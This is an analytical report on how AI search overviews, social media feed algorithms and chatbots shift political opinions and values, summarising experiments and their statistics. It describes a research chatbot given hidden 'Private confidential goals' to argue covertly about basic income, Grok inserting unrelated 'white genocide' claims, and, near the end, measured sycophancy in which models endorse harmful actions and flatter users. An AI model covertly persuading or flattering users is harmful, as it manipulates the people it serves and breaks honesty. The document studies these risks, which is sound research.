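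Participants in both groups also became more progressive, again by similar amounts. The trials were not precise enough to show that replacing search with AI has no effect on politics. The data are consistent with the chatbots having moved political views between about half and one and a half times as much as search did. The trials might not have detected a latent bias of the size that Shu and colleagues found.

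The shift needn't be a problem. If someone finds out that a belief about immigration was false and changes her mind about a policy, most people would call that learning. But accuracy isn't enough to show that a shift is harmless. The accounts of the Seattle strike were accurate too, and people's opinions still depended on which one they had read. Any short summary must leave out most of the facts, and checking each claim against its source, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery did, would not detect a slant in which facts were included.

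The trials also compared chatbots with self-directed search, over nearly 20 minutes of deliberate research. Most searches are much quicker. Someone who glances at an AI overview while looking for something else may learn less from it and think less about what it omits.

### A thousand summaries a year

All the experiments on opinion measured it right after a single session. In everyday use, the exposures are weaker and far more numerous. In Agarwal and Sen's study, ordinary Google users made an average of 98 searches each in two weeks. An overview appeared on 43 percent of those searches, which comes to about 42 overviews per person, or roughly 1,100 a year, from one browser on one computer. The study excluded people who seldom went online, so the average for the whole population is probably lower.

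Very few of these overviews will concern anything like fairness or loyalty. Suppose that one in a hundred does, or eleven a year, and that each shifts opinion by 0.07 SD, half the effect of two default accounts in the history experiment. If the shifts fade by about 4 percent a week, the rate implied by the conversations with a persuasive AI in the previous section, they would level off at around 0.4 SD. That would be a considerable change, but it assumes that all eleven push the same opinion in the same direction. If they concern eleven different subjects and the model leans left on some and right on others, as Aldahoul and colleagues found, the shifts would hardly add up. The total depends much more on how consistent the slant is across subjects than on how far one summary moves a reader.

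The choice of topics probably makes the effects look larger than they would be for settled convictions, and values are among the things people are most settled about. Few people have firm opinions about ranked-choice voting or a strike in 1919, and those who already knew about ranked-choice voting changed their views less. But the chatbots also changed opinions on immigration and policing, where most Americans have heard the arguments many times. People also have to apply their values to new issues. If an overview is the first account someone reads of an issue, it may affect which of her values she thinks is at stake. For example, it might present a rent cap as a question of fairness or of economic freedom.

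Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these shifts last. A brief summary that people skim may well have less lasting effect than a conversation in which they argue back. The browser extension would make a longer study practical, since it can hide overviews from a random group for months without most of them noticing. At the end of their two-week study, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how much they trusted AI-generated information and found no meaningful difference between those who had seen the overviews and those who had not. They did not ask about politics or values.

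## Feed algorithms on X, Facebook and Instagram

Unlike someone who searches for rent caps, people who open a social media feed mostly haven't chosen a subject, and they see what the platform shows them. A chronological feed, the simplest kind, shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. A feed algorithm reorders those posts, hides some, and adds others from accounts the person doesn't follow.

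X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its current algorithm in January 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the system first gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. A model adapted from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, then estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it, lingering on it or blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions like blocking, then adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

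The January release left out the weights, so this example assumes that a like counts for 1 point, a reply for 10 and a block for −50. A post about a local park has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.25. An angry post about immigration has a 10 percent chance of a like, a 3 percent chance of a reply and a 0.2 percent chance of a block, so it scores 0.30. The angry post ranks higher, although the user is only half as likely to like it. This can happen without anyone at the company favouring a side on immigration.

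### Switching the algorithm off in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several large experiments on the two platforms. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and what they saw changed a good deal. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But over three months, the users showed no significant change in political attitudes, political knowledge or affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party and its supporters.

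Other experiments in the project had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 users, and none of eight attitude measures changed. Removing reshared posts made no detectable difference to polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reported an experiment that removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election, and it also found no effect on polarization, views of the candidates or turnout.

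These results are strong evidence that changing a Facebook feed for a few months does little to change political opinions. Iyer collects several explanations the researchers suggested. Politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and persuasion is difficult during a heated campaign. Three months may also be too short. People with chronological feeds also still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked.

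A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either, because Facebook's showed content that was more civil but less trustworthy, and these two changes could have had opposite effects on opinion. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed to observe it, judged the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

### Switching it on at X

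Guess and colleagues removed the feed algorithm for people who already had it, so their study can't show what happens to people when they first get it.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off, without X's cooperation. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed, "Following", and an algorithmic one, "For you". The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and the researchers paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one.

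This gave the researchers two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who didn't. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who didn't.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
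|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed a political activist's account | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 | −0.7 |

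The priorities row gives an average score, and the other rows give shares of people. All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, which falls just short. None of the effects of switching it off is significant.

The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on shifted this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and affective polarization did not change in either experiment.

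Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the average shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the algorithm pushed some users further in a direction they already leaned and barely moved their opponents. That would widen disagreement about policy even though mutual dislike stayed the same.

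To find out what the algorithm promotes, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed was slightly more conservative, with conservative posts making up 17.1 percent of it and 14.6 percent of the chronological feed. Liberal posts made up about a third of both. The share of posts from news organizations differed far more, at 26.7 percent of the chronological feed and 11.3 percent of the algorithmic one. Posts from political activists made up 21.5 percent of the chronological feed and 27.3 percent of the algorithmic one.

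Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), sees the shift as a by-product of ranking by engagement. On this view, the most engaging political posts on X in 2023 happened to be conservative, and the same method could favour the left in another country. Gauthier and colleagues note that results may also depend on what a platform's owner wants. Their data can't separate the two explanations, but users would be pushed in the same direction either way.

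### Why switching it off changed nothing

The formula in the first section cannot produce this result. It adds the same push every week, so after seven weeks people with the algorithm should be 0.12 SD ahead of similar people without it, however quickly the shifts fade. This gap should have appeared in both experiments, because the formula is the same for new and long-time users. But among people who had started with the algorithm, those who gave it up ended within 0.02 SD of those who kept it. The reported P value implies that a move back of more than about 0.03 SD is unlikely, so a small sample doesn't explain the missing gap.

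Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. A chronological feed shows every post from the accounts a user follows, so their posts would keep appearing after the user switched the algorithm off.

The saved feeds support this. At the end of the experiment, the researchers examined people's chronological feeds, including those of people who had been using the algorithmic tab. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had never switched. The algorithm itself had raised the share of conservative posts by only about 3 points, so the accounts people followed may have turned a slight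 slant into a larger one. The 9-point estimate is rough, since few people supplied this data and the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

The asymmetry has other possible explanations. The algorithm may already have moved long-time users as far as it could, and their new opinions may have lasted without any further push. Or the two groups may differ in ways that matter. Someone who switches to a chronological feed has rejected the default, and might react more strongly when a researcher puts her back on it. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but those data would not capture a trait like a desire for control. The experiment did not include the direct test, which would be to switch the algorithm on for some people, switch it off again, and survey them months later.

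If follows are the explanation, they matter a great deal for value drift. The earlier sections treated persistence as a matter of memory, where an argument moves someone and the effect then wears off. But a changed habit can sustain an effect even if each argument fades within days. Suppose Maria, the tenant from the first section, uses the "For you" tab for a few months, follows three campaigners against rent control, and then goes back to the chronological tab. She will still read the campaigners every day. She would probably say she chose them, and she did, but from a selection an algorithm had made. This is far from lock-in, because she can unfollow them in a few seconds.

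It could also explain the null results from Facebook and Instagram. Participants had already chosen their friends, pages and groups while using the algorithmic feed, and a chronological feed would keep showing posts from them. Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation fairly well, because leaving also cuts off the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. In another, from 2020, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

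Still, nobody has shown that switching on Facebook's algorithm changes opinions. About half the posts in the X feeds were political, while politics and news make up a small fraction of what people see on Facebook. Facebook's algorithm may never have changed users' opinions, in which case their habits had no effect to preserve.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

If followed accounts sustain an effect, an experiment that also hides posts from those accounts should be able to reverse it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran a similar experiment on X in the summer of 2024. Their browser extension re-ranked the "For you" feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition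 to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X as usual for three days and then with the extension active for seven. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, regardless of author, and added about 11 extra hostile posts a day for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

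People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. Anger and sadness also changed by roughly 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but a survey the day after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience of X.

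In this experiment, taking something out of the feed did change attitudes. This fits the follow explanation, because the extension also demoted hostile posts from followed accounts. The support is weak, though, because the researchers targeted a particular kind of post and measured a different attitude. The targeting may also explain why affective polarization changed here but not in the study by Gauthier and colleagues, where the algorithm changed the whole mix of the feed.

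Piccardi and colleagues compare the one-week shift to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party, which implies that those feelings have been cooling by only about 0.7 degrees a year. Drift would look like this kind of slow trend, and few people would notice it in themselves. The final survey came too soon to show whether the one-week shift lasts even a month.

All these experiments changed only the participants' feeds, so they missed how the algorithm affects what people write. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a 2025 study of Twitter's engagement-based ranking, points out that people who want an audience learn what the algorithm rewards and write more of it, which changes what everyone reads, including people with chronological feeds. The same study found that posts the algorithm had selected left readers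 with a worse view of their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed did. Readers gave their views right after each post, so the results don't show whether the feeling lasted.

### From opinions on the news to values

The finding that the algorithm changes political opinion comes from the 24 percent of participants who had been using the chronological feed. They were somewhat older, whiter and better educated than the rest, and they used X more often, so the effect on a typical user who tries the algorithm for the first time could be larger or smaller.

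The effect on the whole population is also much smaller than 0.12 SD. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, cites a Pew estimate that 21 percent of US adults use X. Even if all of them moved by 0.12 SD, the average US adult would move by only about 0.025 SD. Laspra adds that journalists and politicians are unusually active on X and repeat what they read there in other media, so its influence probably extends beyond its users.

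The opinions that shifted were also about the news of one summer. People could have picked up each one separately, without any change in a principle such as fairness or loyalty. Views on Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities all moved in the same direction, as they might if people's values had changed, but American parties had taken opposing sides on these subjects and an activist's account may post about all of them. Party identification did not change, which fits the explanation that people picked up the opinions separately.

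The algorithm moved inflation, immigration and crime up people's lists of priorities. This result comes closest to a change in values, because people rank values too. Someone who worries more about crime may eventually rank security above freedom. But she may also be worried only because she read more about crime that month, and worry less once the subject leaves her feed.

A seven-week experiment can't show which of these is more common. If shifts fade by half each week, the effect had already levelled off at 0.12 SD when the researchers measured it. If they fade by 4 percent a week, the rate suggested by conversations with a persuasive AI, the same result implies an eventual shift of nearly 0.5 SD, provided the feed's influence stays constant. A second survey halfway through would have helped to distinguish between the two rates.

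### X's feed since 2023

X has since changed the system that Gauthier and colleagues studied. In January 2023, according to Fortune (2023), Twitter's website began reopening on the tab a user had last viewed, so users who preferred the chronological feed could stay there. X reversed this in late 2025. Social Media Today reported that the app now opened on "For you" every time, and that Grok ranked the "Following" tab too, by predicted engagement. Users can still choose a chronological feed from a menu.

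X has also changed its ranking. In the code from January 2026, it replaced most of the hand-written rules with the model's predictions. In July, it began to favour replies from people a user already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). In October, Musk announced models that better predict how long someone will spend on a post and whether they will read to the end, though it was unclear how this would affect feeds, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the published code, reported that the weights were still changing in early December.

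Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 experiment on the new system, so its political slant could now be stronger, weaker or in another direction. Adding reading time to the ranking might favour long articles over short, angry posts, or whatever people find hardest to look away from. But if the effect works through the accounts people follow, accounts they began following in 2023 could still be in their feeds today, despite any changes X has since made to the ranking.

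A repeat would also be harder to run because the informative group in 2023 was the quarter of users who had not been using the algorithm, and the new defaults have probably made that group much smaller. Researchers could instead recruit people opening their first account, who would have no earlier follows, and track them for a year to see the habits form.

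## A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

A feed algorithm mostly ranks posts that people have already written. A chatbot composes its own text, so a company could have it argue for a policy while it helps someone plan a budget. This would be covert persuasion, arguing for a position inside a conversation about something else without telling the user. In overt persuasion, the conversation is openly about an issue and the AI argues for one side. Nearly all the experiments on chatbots and politics have tested overt persuasion, and they found large effects.

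### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36 and 42 percent of the shift.

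Models instructed to frame their case in moral terms persuaded people less than models given the plain instruction. But each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, whichever strategy the model used. So the models probably changed opinions mostly by changing what people believed was true, and less by changing what they cared about. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

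In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had prepared for weeks. It lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human typing speed. AI also raised more than three times as much money for a children's charity as professional canvassers. But four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect any effect on a new decision to donate.

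Views on candidates seem harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a leading candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, which is still more than a typical campaign video does.

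In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots directly with a campaign video in two experiments with a total of 19,145 people. The issue in this comparison was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

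In all these experiments, the researchers paid the participants and chose what the chatbot would argue about. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the effects in these studies have appeared in real politics.

### An assistant with a private instruction

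In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite this as a blatant case of something a company could do more subtly. They tested a subtle version on people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

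The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences from it. For the first four weeks, participants did weekly tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, to get used to the assistant. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

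In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. Another 632 also kept it, but their final survey included one overt conversation about universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The remaining 1,422 had an assistant with an extra instruction, under the heading "Private confidential goals", to argue against whatever view the user already held on basic income. If the user had no view, the assistant argued for a randomly chosen side.

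The assistant was instructed to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, then mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation. A second model checked the insertions, and if one in a reply's last paragraph seemed forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

Basic income was meant to be an easy topic for covert persuasion, because few Americans have settled opinions about it and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work. AI companies also have some reason to promote it. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

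In the final survey, participants said whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on. They then had a short conversation with a chatbot and answered the same questions again. The chatbot argued about basic income with the overt group and talked about autumn with everyone else.

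| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Median words in sentences naming basic income | 54 | 212 |
| Felt the chatbot was trying to persuade them | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
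| Felt the chatbot was biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

The covert effect barely reached statistical significance in a test that looked for movement in only one direction. The one-point change in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance. By the rule of thumb from the first section, a simple comparison of averages would need nearly 14,000 people per group to reliably detect a shift of 0.034 SD. Velez and colleagues came close with far fewer because they asked each participant about basic income several times before the treatment.

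The assistant shifted people 0.034 SD towards the side it argued, but average support for basic income changed by less. The assistant argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents, so the two effects partly offset each other. A company that wanted more support for the policy would argue for it with everyone. Opponents moved 0.057 SD towards basic income, but the experiment does not show how far supporters would have moved if the assistant had agreed with them.

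### Too few openings

The researchers expected almost everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. The platform then began showing all participants a daily economics story and suggesting economic topics to talk about. These changes nearly doubled the share, though 40 percent of the group had still never seen a mention by the end. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

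Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work topics in 4.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion. An assistant trying to influence opinion on abortion would therefore have had far fewer natural openings.

Data from commercial chatbots look similar. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September 2026. Of these, 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. About one in 10,000 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

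*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyzed conversations from April and May and found that about half a percent were mainly about politics, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3 percent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20 percent relative to other states.

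The increase at the general election was much larger. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 percent of American Claude conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in late September. Most people wanted information, but requests for help deciding were much more likely in contests that get little attention, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know least about these contests, so a slanted answer might have more effect there than the yearly average suggests.

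At 5.75 percent, someone who has ten conversations a week, the minimum for participants to be paid, would have about 30 a year that touch on politics or social issues. That gives a chatbot many chances to influence the person if it shows the same slant in all of them, but very few if it argues only when one particular policy comes up.

### A weak effect on the people it reached

Missed openings cannot explain the whole gap between the covert and overt effects. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If the other members of the group were unaffected, the people it reached would have moved by 0.034/0.51, or about 0.068 SD when calculated from unrounded figures. That is less than a fifth of the overt effect.

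The most obvious reason is that the covert arguments were shorter. When the assistant brought up basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the overt conversations. A passing remark contains few of the factual claims that seem to make chatbots persuasive, and a user who wants help with a budget has little reason to think about the remark.

More remarks did not help either. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings then averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. Attitudes in both thirds moved by about the same amount. But the difference was only about one brief remark per person, so we can infer little about the effect of fifty remarks.

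Some of the gap comes from timing. The survey measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while people in the covert group might have seen their last mention of basic income weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues also looked only at people whose conversations had given the assistant an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. The covert effect in this subgroup was 0.099 SD, including people to whom the assistant had not mentioned the subject. For people with an opening in the previous seven days, it was 0.059 SD. The effect seems to fade quickly, but people who discuss money on the day of a survey may differ from others, and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance.

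If overt persuasion fades as quickly as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.14 SD of the 0.36 SD shift would remain after a month. That is about twice the 0.068 SD shift among the people whom covert persuasion reached, some of whom had seen it less than a month earlier. The fivefold gap in the survey may therefore exaggerate the lasting difference. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that would have measured the lasting difference, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

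An earlier test on the same platform does show how the effect of a covert slant fades. For about a week in July, the researchers gave some participants an assistant that argued for the benefits of social media whenever the subject came up, and gave others a balanced one. They paid participants to bring the subject up. Attitudes moved 0.17 SD towards the favourable view. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and about nine weeks after the test it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

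These figures imply that about 81 percent of a shift remains after each week, compared with the 96 percent suggested by the follow-up to the experiment with elite debaters. At 81 percent, the total shift from a weekly push of 0.01 SD would level off at about 0.05 SD rather than 0.2 SD. The 81 percent estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be as high as 95 percent.

At least in this test, the change in a belief about the evidence lasted longer than the change in the attitude it might have supported. People who had talked to the favourable assistant were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and this difference was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. Their overall judgment of whether social media does more good than harm moved by only 0.07 SD at first and soon returned to where it began.

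### Users sensed the bias

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also about 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because users would be more likely to notice and leave if the assistant raised political topics more often or argued harder.

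These differences are small, little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The covert group trusted the assistant as much as everyone else and sent about as many messages, though the payments may have kept some people from leaving. Participants had also read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot would not be told.

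People may have sensed the bias because a remark about basic income can seem out of place in a conversation about a monthly budget. A slant that only affects answers to questions the user asked might be as hard to notice as the slanted autocomplete was.

### How many overt conversations would equal the covert campaign

One overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, about ten times the 0.034 SD effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. But the covert effect is an average over everyone who had the altered assistant, so overt conversations would need to reach about 9 percent of users (0.034/0.36) to move average opinion as much.

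Because the covert effect is uncertain, the share of users who would need to have an overt conversation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 19 percent. The share also depends on how much the shifts fade. If the overt shift fell to 0.14 SD within a month and the covert shift fell no further, the share would be about 24 percent.

During the eight weeks, only 0.9 percent of people with the unmodified assistant had a conversation in which it argued against their view on basic income, far below 9 percent. Even if each of those conversations had been as persuasive as the overt one, they would have moved the average by only about 0.003 SD. The covert campaign, though weak, would therefore have more total influence on a subject that users seldom raise.

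A user who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If election conversations were spread evenly across users at the late-September rate, about a third of users would have at least one in that time. In practice, these conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, whom Velez and colleagues expect to be the hardest to persuade. Requests for voting advice are rarer, and at their rate fewer than 1 percent of users would make one in eight weeks. A chatbot could therefore pass the 9 percent mark if it argued for a candidate whenever someone mentioned the election, but not if it did so only when asked for voting advice.

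A campaign could also start the conversations itself. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is too small to make getting people's attention unimportant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that messages tend to vary much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

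Asking a chatbot about basic income and getting a one-sided argument is also everyday use, so the experiment doesn't compare everyday use with a high-stakes deployment. Instead, it gives some reason to worry less about passing remarks and more about the answers people get when they ask about a subject directly.

### What a longer or broader slant might do

The assistant raised basic income in about one conversation in thirty and otherwise behaved normally. A latent bias, like the liberal framing in GPT-4o's accounts of historical events, could affect which facts and objections a model includes in every conversation that involves a judgment. The experiment gives no estimate of how that would affect users.

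Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a company could steer users generally left or right instead of on one issue, but they argue that this would change answers on many topics and give outside auditors more chances to detect it. They propose putting the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly and watching for more politicized answers. This should work well against a sudden change to a chatbot's instructions, as in the Grok episode. It would work less well against a slant present since a model's release, because auditors would have no earlier answers to compare, so they would first have to agree on what a neutral answer looks like.

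A company could also train a slant into the model. Velez and colleagues used only written instructions, and they note that training can make models more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. An increase that large would bring the covert effect to about 0.05 SD, which is still small. For a much larger effect, the company would have to train the assistant to find more openings, or to spread the slant across subjects so that it didn't need openings. Campaigns could also publish web pages designed for chatbots to find and cite, which would bias an assistant's sources without the company's involvement.

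Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to have even less effect on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election than it had on basic income. This seems right for a single policy on which people have already taken sides. It is less clear for small judgments outside party politics, such as how much an adult child owes an ageing parent, because people may have no position to defend.

Eight weeks is too short to show what would happen over years. Weekly surveys found no sign that the covert effect was growing, but they included only one question about basic income and could have missed a slow trend. If the assistant had kept giving the same weekly push, the shift of 0.034 SD at eight weeks would have levelled off at about 0.04 SD if 81 percent of the accumulated shift survived each week, 0.12 SD if 96 percent did, and 0.44 SD if 99 percent did. The evidence on fading supports the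 lower figures, but it concerns opinions about policies and social media, and nobody has measured how quickly a shift in values fades.

None of the three survey questions measured a value either. The closest was whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on, which is both a principle about what people owe each other and a view of a policy. The weekly surveys also covered other policies, so the researchers may already have some of the data needed to check whether that principle changed.

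Velez and colleagues caution that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may become more common as people use chatbots in more parts of their lives. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks when the covert persuasion began. The effect was 0.060 SD among those who trusted it and 0.021 SD among those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

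## Personal and moral advice from chatbots

Advice is the everyday use of chatbots closest to values. If a user asks whether she owes her sister an apology, the answer depends on the relative weight of honesty, loyalty and self-respect, even if it never mentions them. Advice is also harder to ignore than a passing remark, such as one about basic income in a conversation about her budget, because she has asked for it and may act on it the same day.

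### How many people ask

In a Gallup survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68 percent had asked AI for advice, 82 percent had looked up information with it and 33 percent had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026; sample size from Век, *Исследование*, 2026). Many of those who asked for advice may have done so only once or twice, since nearly half of the respondents in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI no more than a few times in the past month.

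In surveys about more personal subjects, the share of people who report using chatbots is lower but still large. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Pew found 20 percent of American adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, twice the share among all adults. Another survey found that nearly half of Americans under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

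Advice makes up a smaller share of conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in roughly 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The share for guidance in ChatGPT is much higher, at 28.3 percent, probably in part because Anthropic left out requests for general information. Of the personal guidance requests to Claude, 27 percent were about health, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent money. At these rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would ask for personal guidance about 31 times a year, including about four times on relationships.

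### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They tested the models on 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Forum members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong.

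On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the paper labels each model's result on the general requests with its difference from the human rate of 39 percent. If so, a typical model endorsed nearly nine in ten of the actions in those requests, counting only replies that took a clear position. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful actions.

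The news site The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

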